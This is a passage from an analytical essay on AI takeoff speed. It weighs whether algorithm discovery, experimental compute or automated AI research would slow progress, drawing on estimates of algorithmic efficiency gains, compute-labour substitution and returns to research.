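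One trial can't show how long such weaknesses will last, but the Remote Labor Index has been run on several generations of models. It tests AI on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best AI completed 2.5% of projects when the index came out, and that Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, completed 15.8%.

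AI could climb from 15.8% to human level on freelance projects much faster than the first few scores suggest. In the FrontierMath example, steady progress took a model from 12% to 70% in six months. Freelance projects vary more in difficulty than the equally hard questions in that example, so the climb should be more gradual.

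## Is the discovery of better algorithms the slow step?

Greenblatt expects the first brain-like systems to be a thousand times less efficient than the human brain, and he proposes this gap as a possible rate-limiter. Even so, he thinks these systems would beat people at some specific tasks. Developers could run them in the data centres already built for LLMs, but would then have to wait for more chips. Meanwhile, researchers would have to find better algorithms to close the gap.

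How long it takes to discover better algorithms depends partly on whether efficiency gains come from many small discoveries or a few large ones. A thousandfold gain could consist of 38 improvements of 20% each, ten doublings, or three tenfold breakthroughs. Byrnes asked Greenblatt what LLM developers do differently from 2019 to get the same results with less compute. Greenblatt replied that much of it is secret and nobody has a very good public account of the improvements since GPT-3.

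### Explaining a 22,000-fold gain

In November 2025, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT tried to explain part of this history in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started from an earlier estimate by Epoch AI, whose researchers had compared hundreds of language models. Epoch's researchers concluded that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, halving it about every eight months.

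Gundlach's group first ran ablation experiments on a small model to measure how much compute each improvement saved. They tested the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the model's weights), how the model tracks word order, and several other standard components. Most of these improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

Multiplying the separate gains from each change also implied a 21.7-fold gain over the older kind of model, but together the changes gave only 7.9-fold. Published estimates for mixture-of-experts designs (2-fold), better data (3-fold) and better ways of splitting up text (1.6-fold) bring the total to about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

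Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain by comparing models of different sizes. Before 2017, many language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a text one word at a time and keep a running memory of it. A Transformer can look back at all the earlier words directly. In the experiments, LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as Transformers to reach a low level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the size of models in 2017, the group estimated that the Transformer's advantage was about 77-fold, and it kept growing as models got bigger.

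The other important change corrected a rule that OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan published in 2020 for dividing a growing compute budget between a larger model and more training text. Under that rule, 100 times the compute meant a model about 29 times as large but only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022, while developing a model named Chinchilla, DeepMind researchers found that the two should grow equally, in this case tenfold each. The mistake did little harm in small models and much more in large ones.

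| Change | Gain at 2023 compute levels | Number of doublings |
|---|---|---|
| LSTMs to Transformers | 352-fold | 8.5 |
| Correct balance of model size and data | 3.7-fold | 1.9 |
| Everything else the group counted | 2.6-fold | 1.4 |
| Total | About 3,360-fold | 11.7 |

Two changes therefore accounted for 88% of the doublings. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than Epoch's estimate. The difference could come from data, errors in the extrapolation or many small improvements that nobody tested.

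### How one discovery can look like steady progress

Suppose researchers switch to a new method in 2018, when it needs a tenth as much compute as the old one, and its advantage doubles each time they use ten times as much compute. They then discover nothing for six years, but keep training bigger models.

| Year | Compute used | Advantage over the old method | Improvement in the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
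| 2018 | 1 | 10-fold | – |
| 2020 | 10 | 20-fold | None |
| 2022 | 100 | 40-fold | None |
| 2024 | 1,000 | 80-fold | None |

Efficiency doubles every two years when each year's model is compared with the old method, but a researcher who still had only the 2018 budget would have gained no efficiency since 2018.

Gundlach's group finds the same effect in real models. The efficiency of a series of growing mixture-of-experts Transformers rises by about 63% a year when they measure it against LSTMs, but doesn't rise at all when they measure it against ordinary Transformers.

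Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* applies this to a developer whose compute stops growing. In the first version of the MIT paper, efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 for developers who kept increasing their compute, but 155-fold for a developer who stayed at 10¹⁸ operations per training run. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months with growing compute and about every 13 months with fixed compute. Most of the gain at fixed compute came from one change, the switch to Transformers.

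These figures depend on a very long extrapolation. The LSTM experiments used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations each, and the 2023 estimate is for models that used over 100,000 times as many. If the gap between the two trends were 25% narrower or wider, the total gain could range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Better training settings for LSTMs might also shrink the Transformer's advantage, since few people have studied how to train large LSTMs well.

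The share of the gain from the two big changes is less sensitive, staying above half in all these checks. MIT FutureTech, the group's lab, put it at 91% in the first version, using 2025 compute levels. Anson Ho, who led the original 22,000-fold estimate, complained in Epoch AI's newsletter about the size of the extrapolation, but he accepts that much of the progress he measured probably came from scaling up a handful of innovations.

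### What has improved since 2018?

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) uses the MIT results to answer the question he had asked Greenblatt. He writes that he is not remotely an expert on the subject, and sorts the improvements into five kinds.

| Kind of improvement | Examples | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning methods | Network designs, optimizers | Up to about 10-fold since 2018, apart from the Transformer |
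| Longer inputs | Ways to handle long documents with less memory | Very important, no figure |
| Tuning for particular hardware | Less precise arithmetic, faster chip code | Perhaps 20-fold over a crude first version, 3-fold over a later one |
| Data | Text written by experts or by larger models | Important, no overall figure |
| New abilities | Step-by-step reasoning, images, tools | Important, but hard to express as efficiency |

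A tenfold improvement since 2018 is about 30% a year, far below the usual estimates. Tuning software to the hardware can add to that, but Byrnes argues that these gains can't keep compounding, because no program can use more than 100% of a chip and no number can take up less than one bit. Much of this tuning only prevents losses as developers connect more chips.

He tested his account on nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. Nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that the saving might break down like this:

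6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning methods) × 2.5 (hardware tuning) × 8 (better data) = 600

He chose these factors to show that his account could fit the total, so they aren't measurements. An experiment published seven months later gave a similar balance. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models, pairing model designs from different years with public datasets from different years. From 2019 to 2025, better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better model designs 3.7-fold. Beren Millidge had already argued in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that calling these gains "algorithmic progress" is misleading.

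But the new designs may have contributed more than results from small models suggest. Patel and Han think the designs mattered mainly because they made very large training runs possible, for example by keeping training stable. Careful data selection may also help small models more than large ones, which have the capacity to learn from lower-quality text.

### What Byrnes may have missed

Byrnes originally estimated that core methods had improved 3- to 5-fold, beyond the gains from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction. He raised his estimate to 10-fold after commenters pointed out how much the MIT experiments had left out. One commenter listed 15 techniques from recent Chinese models and credited one of them, a new optimizer called Muon, with a twofold gain on its own. A member of the MIT group replied that the paper covers work only up to mid-2023, before many of these techniques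 came into use.

The same commenter argued that companies keep large improvements secret. DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher reached a given score on a common-sense test with about a tenth of the compute that two openly documented models from 2023 needed, and nothing in DeepMind's paper obviously explained the difference. Byrnes answered that Gopher had trained on about 20 times as much text from books, so the data could account for it. Neither could rule out the other's explanation.

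Another commenter objected to treating reasoning as a separate category, because if reinforcement learning lets a small model match a much larger one, it saves compute like any other improvement. Ho's newsletter estimates that early reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold gain on some science and mathematics tests, which is as much as Byrnes allows for all core methods since 2018. But reasoning models use more compute to answer each question, which offsets part of the saving in training.

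Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a much higher estimate in 2025, guessing that algorithmic gains had reached about fourfold a year. He said that leading companies regularly find improvements, many around 1.2-fold, some around 2-fold and a very few around 10-fold.

Byrnes suspects double counting. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity, then buys more chips, and the extra communication between chips cuts utilization to 40%. Its engineers then restore it to 60%. They might record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but an outsider would see only a company with more chips. Byrnes, who has never trained an LLM, admits that it feels strange to correct Amodei on this.

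### A contest with dozens of records

The best public evidence for a long tail comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible. Because the target never changes, growth in model size can't inflate the results. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (Gundlach, 2026) uses the contest as a second measure of progress.

METR (2026) sorted the contest's records by how deep each idea was and where it came from. Some were substantial inventions, such as Muon, which originated in the contest. Others took almost no thought, such as one set by upgrading a standard software library, which Byrnes says made training 9% faster. A reader of Byrnes's post analysed the record times and found that the gains per record shrank after about the twelfth record and then followed a steadier trend.

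So a long tail exists, at least for speed on a particular set of chips, but AI has started to work through it. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026) describes two AI agents that made about 10,000 training runs over two weeks in a version of the contest where contestants can change only the optimizer and some related settings. The better agent reached the target in 2,930 training steps, compared with the human record of 2,990.

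That is an improvement of only 2%, and it took about 14,000 hours of chip time. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made gains of about 1% and 1.5% in METR's own test. Two older models made no real progress. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the AI-generated ideas could be usable, though many weren't very original.

Small improvements can add up even if they aren't original. According to Patel and Han, Greenblatt similarly argues that much past progress came from data changes that an automated researcher could find by training models on different datasets and comparing the results. If human researchers are the reason these gains have taken years, a large supply of AI researchers could make them much faster.

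### Catching up with earlier models

The highest estimates of algorithmic progress come from measuring how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looks at models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of ability, Scher fitted a line through the models that had set a new record for the least training compute. The median rate of decline was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. Scher's overall guess was 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true rate lies between 2-fold and 200-fold.

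As a check, he compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The newer one came out seven and a half months after the older one and performed better with about a tenth of the training compute, which is equivalent to a 40-fold reduction in compute per year.

One critic replied that the method was plainly unreliable, because the rates for individual ability levels ran from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. The critic added that newer models may have had more training aimed at the tests, and that reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to use. The critic still agreed that 3-fold was too low, and forecast that the compute needed to match one leading model would fall about 13-fold in the following year.

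Part of this speed comes from *distillation*, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's performance and used 3% of its training compute. Estimates like Scher's usually leave out the compute used to train the larger model. The leading developer has no better model to distill, so these rates overstate how quickly algorithms advance the frontier.

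Ho guesses that overall progress is about 10-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2- to 50-fold. At 10-fold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho finds this hard to reconcile with their fairly similar designs, and thinks better data and growing compute explain most of the gain.

Greenblatt's gap is partly a catch-up problem. Developers would already have an expensive system with the ability they wanted, and could use its output to train a cheaper one. At 20-fold a year, they would close a thousandfold gap in about 2.3 years. But a system trained this way doesn't normally go far beyond the one it learned from, and Byrnes doesn't expect brain-like AI to learn by imitation at all.

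### Would a new paradigm start a thousandfold behind?

Byrnes studied LLMs because of an older disagreement about machine learning. On one view, which he associates with Christiano, researchers soon get close to the best efficiency that their data and hardware allow. Christiano wrote in 2018 that 20 good graduate students from 1990, with the computers, data and software tools of 2017, could plausibly have come close to that year's AI in three years. On the other view, efficiency can always improve by orders of magnitude, but finding the improvements takes thousands of person-years. Byrnes thinks the history of LLMs fits the first view better. He agrees with Christiano on this point but uses it to argue against Christiano's view that takeoff will be smooth.

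Slow progress in core methods could mean that little is left to find, but it could also mean that what is left is hard to find. At 30% a year, closing a thousandfold gap would take 26 years. If brain-like AI started that far behind, Byrnes's own figure would support a slow takeoff. It supports a fast one only if the first working version is already close to its limit.

The Transformer was close to its limit in some respects. Forethought reports that when Gundlach's group rebuilt a small Transformer with several of its original components, it needed only about 1.3 times as much compute as a modern one. At 2023 compute levels, the Chinchilla correction and all the smaller changes in the MIT table together come to about tenfold, far short of a thousandfold.

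But the Transformer built on decades of work on neural networks, including good optimizers and chips that suited it. A brain-like method might be able to use less of that work. Nobody has built one, so Greenblatt's thousandfold gap and Byrnes's much smaller one are both guesses.

A history of progress through a few large steps doesn't guarantee a fast takeoff either. Researchers published the LSTM in 1997 and the Transformer in 2017. If superintelligence requires two or three more ideas of that size after the first impressive results, finding them could take decades at that pace. Each idea would help quickly once someone had it, which fits Byrnes's forecast if brain-like AI needs only one.

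OpenAI's recent progress has been uneven. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) reports that the prediction error of its base models on a fixed set of data was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the newest. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which came almost three years earlier, and that the error then fell sharply by GPT-6.2. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI attributes the improvement in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation. The scores can't show how much of the 2026 improvement came from new ideas.

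OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects AI to shorten the wait for such ideas. He says people have often overlooked simple ideas for years, and that AI could produce an avalanche of them as soon as 2027. If he is right, a shortage of large ideas would fail the fourth test for a rate-limiter, which is that AI researchers can't remove it quickly either.

Improvements that depend on scale are harder for AI researchers to speed up, because a developer needs large training runs to benefit from them and sometimes even to notice them. Ho concludes that earlier forecasts overstated the role of research effort in gains that came from growing compute. With a fixed stock of chips, a million AI researchers might understand a method perfectly and still be unable to use it at the scale where it helps.

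Forethought, however, argues that if each increase in compute makes new kinds of improvement possible, an AI research force that starts with much larger clusters might find many ideas that never worked before. Past progress at fixed compute would then be a poor guide to future progress. Ho also allows that someone could find methods that gain far more from existing levels of compute, though he suspects this is hard because nobody has done it yet.

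Better data may also offer a way around the limit, if developers can improve it without larger training runs. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) predicts that data shortages will slow such an explosion but not stop it.

For LLMs, finding better algorithms looks like a slow step mainly where it requires more compute. That constraint would largely not apply to brain-like AI if Byrnes is right that it needs very little compute, because researchers could test each new idea at full size within days or weeks.

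## Is computing power for experiments the slow step?

Researchers can rarely be sure in advance that a change to an AI system will help, so they train models with and without it and compare the results. If the change only helps in large models, the test models have to be large too. That takes a lot of chips, and a new chip factory takes years to build. A million AI researchers might therefore have ideas much faster than they could test them on the existing chips.

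### Three uses of compute

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish three uses of compute in AI development. *Training compute* produces the finished model, *experimental compute* tests ideas, and *inference compute* runs the AI systems that help with the research. A developer short of inference compute can't run many of these systems. If it is short only of experimental compute, it can run them, but they have to wait to test their ideas.

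Experiments and other exploratory work already take most of the money that AI companies spend on computing power for research. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which 9.6% paid for the final training runs of models it released. The rest went on experiments, basic research, unreleased models and generating training data. The share for final runs was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese AI companies.

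Both Chinese companies were following OpenAI, so they might have saved on experiments by copying what worked. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, but Z.ai's doesn't. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that borrowed ideas probably can't make up for a tenfold gap in compute, partly because followers still have to find out which ideas work.

A newer use of chips is running AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Once AI does all the research, the same chips will have to run both the AI researchers and the experiments. A reader of Josephson's article estimated that cutting compute to a fifth would slow algorithmic progress by a factor of about 2 with human researchers and about 3.5 with AI researchers. On that estimate, automation would make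 research more dependent on chips.

### How Whitfill and Wu measured the trade-off

The company records that Whitfill and Wu used to estimate σ cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. (Those years add up to 25 observations, although their tables report 27.) For each company and year they estimated four quantities:

- *H*, the number of staff, from a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other employees.
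- *K*, the compute used for research, which they set at a third of the compute used to train the company's notable models.
- *w*, the average wage, from DeepMind's accounts for 2014–2023 and OpenAI's for 2016–2018. They filled the gaps with job advertisements, salary websites and news reports.
- *r*, the price of compute, from the rental price of the chips the company was probably using.

If companies minimise their costs, the constant-elasticity formula implies that

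ln(*K*/*H*) = σ ln(*w*/*r*) + constant

Whitfill and Wu fitted this equation to the data, with a separate constant for each company. They estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. That is far above 1, so compute and labour looked like strong substitutes.

They then allowed for the growing size of the largest models. If training a leading model takes an amount of compute *T*, the number of experiments a company can run at that size is *K*/*T*. Using this number in place of *K* in the formula gives

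ln(*K*/*H*) = σ ln(*w*/*r*) + (1 − σ) ln *T* + constant

This time σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ really is zero, hiring more researchers achieves nothing unless the company can also run more large experiments.

### Why one change reverses the conclusion

Suppose compute becomes 10 times cheaper relative to wages, and a company responds by giving each researcher 100 times as much compute. The company has switched heavily towards compute, and σ is 2 by the first equation.

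But suppose the largest models also take 100 times as much compute as before. Each researcher can then run only as many large experiments as in the past. Those experiments have become 10 times as expensive relative to wages, yet the number per researcher hasn't fallen, so σ is 0 by the second equation.

Chips got cheaper and models got bigger between 2014 and 2024, so the same records fit both explanations. The rough estimate of research compute makes the two even harder to separate. Whitfill and Wu set *K* at a third of *T*, so training compute appears on both sides of the second equation, which makes a close fit almost automatic.

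Denain and Wu's figures also suggest that the one-third ratio is far too low. They imply that in 2024 OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research as on final training runs. If the ratio were wrong by the same factor every year, correcting it would change only the constant, not σ. But if the ratio rose or fell over the decade, both estimates of σ could be wrong, and one year of data from each of three companies isn't enough to show a trend.

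Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis in several ways:

| Version | σ, total research compute | σ, large experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1 and 2.58 is above it. In practice, the difference might not matter much. If labour grew without limit, a σ of 0.89 with equal weights on compute and labour would still let research become about 300 times as productive. The choice between total compute and large experiments matters far more.

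The companies' own yearly records of experimental compute would remove the need to assume a ratio. The randomised trials that Cunningham and colleagues want could also help, especially if they varied both a team's total budget and the size of the largest experiment it could run. If teams limited to small experiments discovered just as much, total compute would be the right measure. If they fell behind and extra researchers didn't help them catch up, large experiments would be the bottleneck.

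### Could AI researchers manage with smaller experiments?

Davidson, writing for Forethought, argues that researchers need experiments rather than compute itself, and that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a new method halves the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, a developer can run twice as many experiments at that level on the same chips.

One reply is that only experiments close to the size of the largest models matter, and better algorithms don't increase the number of those. Davidson points out that the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew much faster than the supply of chips. He says algorithmic progress would have slowed if these experiments were essential.

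Josephson, in Epoch AI's newsletter, answers that "small" experiments have become much bigger. A test on a few hundred H100 chips is small compared with training GPT-4, but huge by the standards of a few years earlier. These experiments may have kept progress going, and they would stop growing if the stock of chips were fixed.

That weakens Davidson's historical evidence, but a fixed stock of chips would now be large. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. A million are enough for dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once. Even if its supply had stopped growing then, OpenAI could have routinely run experiments on that scale.

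Josephson also doubts that small tests would find the most valuable ideas. Three improvements that help at any size together reduced the compute needed for a small model by a factor of 3.5, while he credits the biggest scale-dependent advances with gains of 10- to 50-fold. Multi-query attention, for example, reduces the memory a model needs. Researchers tested it in 2019 mainly on small models, which had memory to spare, so its value wasn't obvious until models grew. But a researcher who knew that large models would run short of memory might have predicted the benefit without a large test.

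Davidson thinks abundant AI labour could find many such savings. AI researchers could choose ideas more carefully, design more informative experiments, stop unpromising ones early and improve every piece of the software. They might also waste less computing power. Denain and Wu note that failed jobs, debugging and idle time make research less efficient in its use of chips than final training runs.

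To estimate the combined effect, Davidson asks how fast research could go with unlimited labour and today's chips. Epoch AI's researchers had cited a σ of 0.7, estimated from American manufacturing. Davidson calculates that this implies a limit of about six times the present speed. He doubts that the estimate applies to AI research, because a washing-machine factory has no equivalent of running a smaller experiment. He finds any limit below ten times implausible and thinks it is probably above thirty. He also cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how fast progress would be if all their colleagues became as good as the best one. Their median guess, made without having seen this happen, was six times as fast.

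A reader of the Forethought post objected that both sides assume companies have a balanced mix of labour and compute today. The reader's example was a world with the same chips but only one person doing AI research, who thinks ten times more slowly than an ordinary researcher. The same formula would imply that billions of superintelligences could speed up this person's research only by a modest factor, which is absurd. Compute has grown much faster than the number of researchers, so labour may already be the scarcer input. If it is, adding AI researchers would help more than the usual calculation implies.

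Compute can hold research back even if there is no ceiling. Ho and Whitfill guess that compute takes two-thirds of research spending. At σ = 1, this implies that a thousand times as much labour would produce only ten times as much research output. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, they calculate that this effect alone would keep AI progress from accelerating indefinitely without more chips. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that better software could achieve the equivalent of 100,000 times more training compute within a year, on existing hardware alone.

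### How far do small results carry?

In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Lourie, Cho and colleagues tested how well small language models predict the behaviour of larger ones. They trained models with 4 million to 34 million parameters, or adjustable weights, and fitted a *scaling law*, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of training text. They then checked its predictions on models with up to 268 million parameters.

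The predictions worked only after a long search for good training settings, such as how much to adjust the weights at each step. With 4 or 16 combinations of settings tried for each model size, no reliable law appeared. With 64, the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. The largest test model was eight times the size of the largest model used to fit the law. Training a model eight times as large on eight times as much text takes 64 times the compute.

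Small models were much more sensitive to their settings. About 8% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million. A researcher who tries only a few settings on a small model may therefore reject a good idea because of bad luck. AI systems doing research could try many more settings, and this would take little computing power, since one run with a billion parameters uses as much as 65,536 runs with 4 million.

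Lourie and colleagues then tried their approach on a question that had taken the field nearly three years to settle. Researchers had disagreed about whether a language model's normalization layers, which keep the numbers passing through the network within a steady range, should go before or after each main processing step. The small experiments used as much compute as a handful of billion-parameter runs and favoured putting the layers before each step, which is now standard.

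But Lourie and colleagues didn't settle it by extrapolation alone. The law predicted that the losing design would eventually win at sizes beyond those tested if the two designs could have different minimum errors, but that the winner would stay ahead if they shared the same minimum. They chose the standard design partly because it was easier to tune, and they already knew which answer the field had accepted.

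Small experiments therefore look more useful than many researchers had thought, but only for predicting how somewhat larger models will perform. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the law to different samples of their runs, the predictions agreed for models near the sizes tested but diverged for larger ones. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, about 2,500 times as many as the largest model in the study. Reliable predictions at that size would take several more rounds of experiments on increasingly large models, and the last rounds would be expensive.

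The approach also doesn't work for research on training data, which has produced much of the recent progress. It only works if models with the same prediction error have the same abilities, and this stops being true when the data change. Forethought describes a paper that found that removing low-quality text from training data helps when compute is scarce, but that with enough compute it is best to remove nothing. Researchers relying on a small test would have made the wrong choice for a large model.

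### How quickly is the supply growing?

The stock of chips is still growing, though more slowly than it did. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. This is a 2.5-fold increase each year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Supply can still jump. For example, the capacity of the AI chips Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

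The capacity to run AI agents is growing faster than total computing capacity. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the former had grown 4.6-fold over one year and the latter 2.6-fold. If this continues, the supply of AI labour will keep growing faster than the supply of experiments, making experiments more likely to be the bottleneck.

Leading companies have expanded even faster by renting a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI's capacity grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, or roughly fourfold a year. No company can increase its share forever, and local opposition is also hindering expansion. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

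How long compute could hold back a takeoff depends on how much more of it superintelligence would require:

| Extra compute needed | Time at 2.6-fold a year | Time at 4-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 2.4 years | 1.7 years |
| 100 times | 4.8 years | 3.3 years |
| 1,000 times | 7.2 years | 5 years |

If researchers needed 100 or 1,000 times as much computing power and couldn't make do with less, takeoff would be smooth, because each year's new chips would allow some progress. If they needed only ten times as much, superintelligence might be delayed by no more than two years. Nobody knows which row of the table applies to LLMs, and better algorithms could reduce the computing power required.

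Compute doesn't seem about to stop progress. According to Globaia, METR examined AI research at Anthropic in October 2026 and saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months. METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times, and outsiders can't check its reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic was also buying compute very quickly, so the assessment is weak evidence about how Anthropic would do with a fixed supply.

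### What if a new paradigm needs very little compute?

Byrnes estimates that ten H100s running at full speed could train a brain-like AI to adult level in 23 days. The table compares this with larger requirements, assuming that OpenAI used half of its chips at the end of 2025 for research, in line with Epoch AI's estimate for that year.

| Operations for one training run | H100s needed for 23 days | Runs OpenAI could do at once |
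|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²² (Byrnes's estimate) | 10 | About 87,000 |
| 2 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4) | 10,000 | About 87 |
| 10²⁶ (Greenblatt's example of a brain-like system trained on human data) | 50,000 | About 17 |
| 10²⁷ | 500,000 | 1 or 2 |

Real training runs rarely use more than about a third of a chip's maximum speed, so the numbers in the last column should be divided by at least three. Even so, if Byrnes is right, OpenAI could test tens of thousands of ideas at full size every few weeks, and a university group with a hundred chips could do around 50 full-size runs a year. Nobody would need small experiments, so it wouldn't matter how well they predict large ones.

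Compute might still be scarce for other purposes. A superintelligence might need a much larger network than a system at the level of a human adult, and running many copies could take a lot of memory. But the chips that companies have already bought for LLMs would be available for both.

Greenblatt's thousandfold inefficiency wouldn't necessarily make compute a bottleneck either. If training took a thousand times as much compute as Byrnes expects, it would take about as much as GPT-4's training did, and a leading company could still run dozens of full-size experiments at once. OpenAI would run seriously short of compute for experiments only if Byrnes's estimate were at least ten thousand times too low.

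## Does automating AI research remove the bottleneck?

A limited number of people still direct most AI research. If AI could do this work instead, a company could add researchers as fast as it could run more copies of its model. Each improvement would also make these AI researchers better or cheaper to run, so they might find the next one sooner. This feedback could end the shortage of research labour, or progress could still be held up by a few tasks that only people can do.

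### The feedback loop

Suppose AI does all the research at a company, and the company's number of chips stays the same. If the AI researchers find a way to run themselves on half the compute, the company can run twice as many of them. They will then make the next such discovery sooner if it is less than twice as hard.

The outcome depends on the *returns to research*, or *r*, which is how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort, *E*, doubles once. In the simplest model, efficiency is proportional to *Eʳ*, and the research done each month is proportional to efficiency. Each doubling of *E* takes twice as much research as the last, but the AI workforce is 2ʳ times as productive, so the doubling takes 2 ÷ 2ʳ, or 2^(1−*r*), times as long.

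If *r* is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If *r* is 1.07, each takes about 5% less time, and if *r* is 0.8, about 15% more. In this model, any *r* above 1 leads to a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI progress keeps accelerating without more chips or more human researchers.

Researchers estimate *r* from past research done by people, dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, 2025) puts *r* between 1 and 4, based on the speed of progress in different fields. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Thomas Houlden, 2025) uses computer vision, and *Estimating idea production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) uses computer chess. Tadepalli lists these estimates with his own and two by Ho and Whitfill.

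The table's last column shows how long a thousandfold gain in efficiency would take in the simplest model if the first doubling of cumulative research took six months.

| Estimate | Field | Central *r* | Range | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 12.5 years |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 3.9 years |
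| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 2.6 years |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 2.3 years |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 1 year |
| Eth and Davidson | Several | – | 1–4 | 7 months to 5 years |

An *r* slightly above 1 doesn't make takeoff much shorter than an *r* of exactly 1. Progress never accelerates when *r* is exactly 1, and the thousandfold gain takes five years. Raising *r* to 1.07 makes progress accelerate, but only shortens that time to just under four years. The uncertainty in each estimate of *r* matters much more. The gain would take nine months at one end of Tadepalli's range and more than 5,000 years at the other.

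Tadepalli's central figure also depends on what counts as research effort. He estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and the staff of leading AI companies about 2.4-fold, which gives an *r* just above 1. If compute for experiments also counts, research effort has grown about 3.2-fold a year, and *r* falls to 0.8. His efficiency figure is an average of four estimates that vary widely. The fall in the cost of running models at a fixed score on a science test would alone give an *r* of about 1.4. The improvements that work equally well at any scale, which Gundlach's group put at 2.6-fold over 11 years, would alone give about 0.1.

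### Doing more tasks and doing them more cheaply

The simplest model assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of computer-science freshmen would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His own model divides research into many tasks and lets AI improve in both *capability*, the share of tasks it can do at all, and *efficiency*, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of inference compute.

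The next table is for a hypothetical company with 1,000 human researchers. It uses Tadepalli's formula, with his σ of 0.61, to show how many human researchers it would take to match the company's total output.

| Work its AI could do with the company's chips | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 80% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| As much as 2,000 people | 2,700 | 3,000 |
| As much as 1 million people | 5,800 | 52,000 |

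Raising capability from 50% to 80% adds little in the first row, because the same chips have to cover more tasks. Making the AI 500 times as efficient only about doubles output in the first column, because people still have to do half the tasks. Together, the two changes multiply output by 19.

Research then feeds back into both efficiency and capability. Tadepalli's *efficiency returns* are the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles, like the *r* of the simplest model. Capability sets a ceiling, which is the most research the company could do with unlimited inference compute. The ceiling rises as AI takes over tasks that only people could do before, and *capability returns* are the number of times it doubles when cumulative research doubles. An explosion requires both returns to be above 1. If either is lower, progress eventually slows, however high the other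 is.

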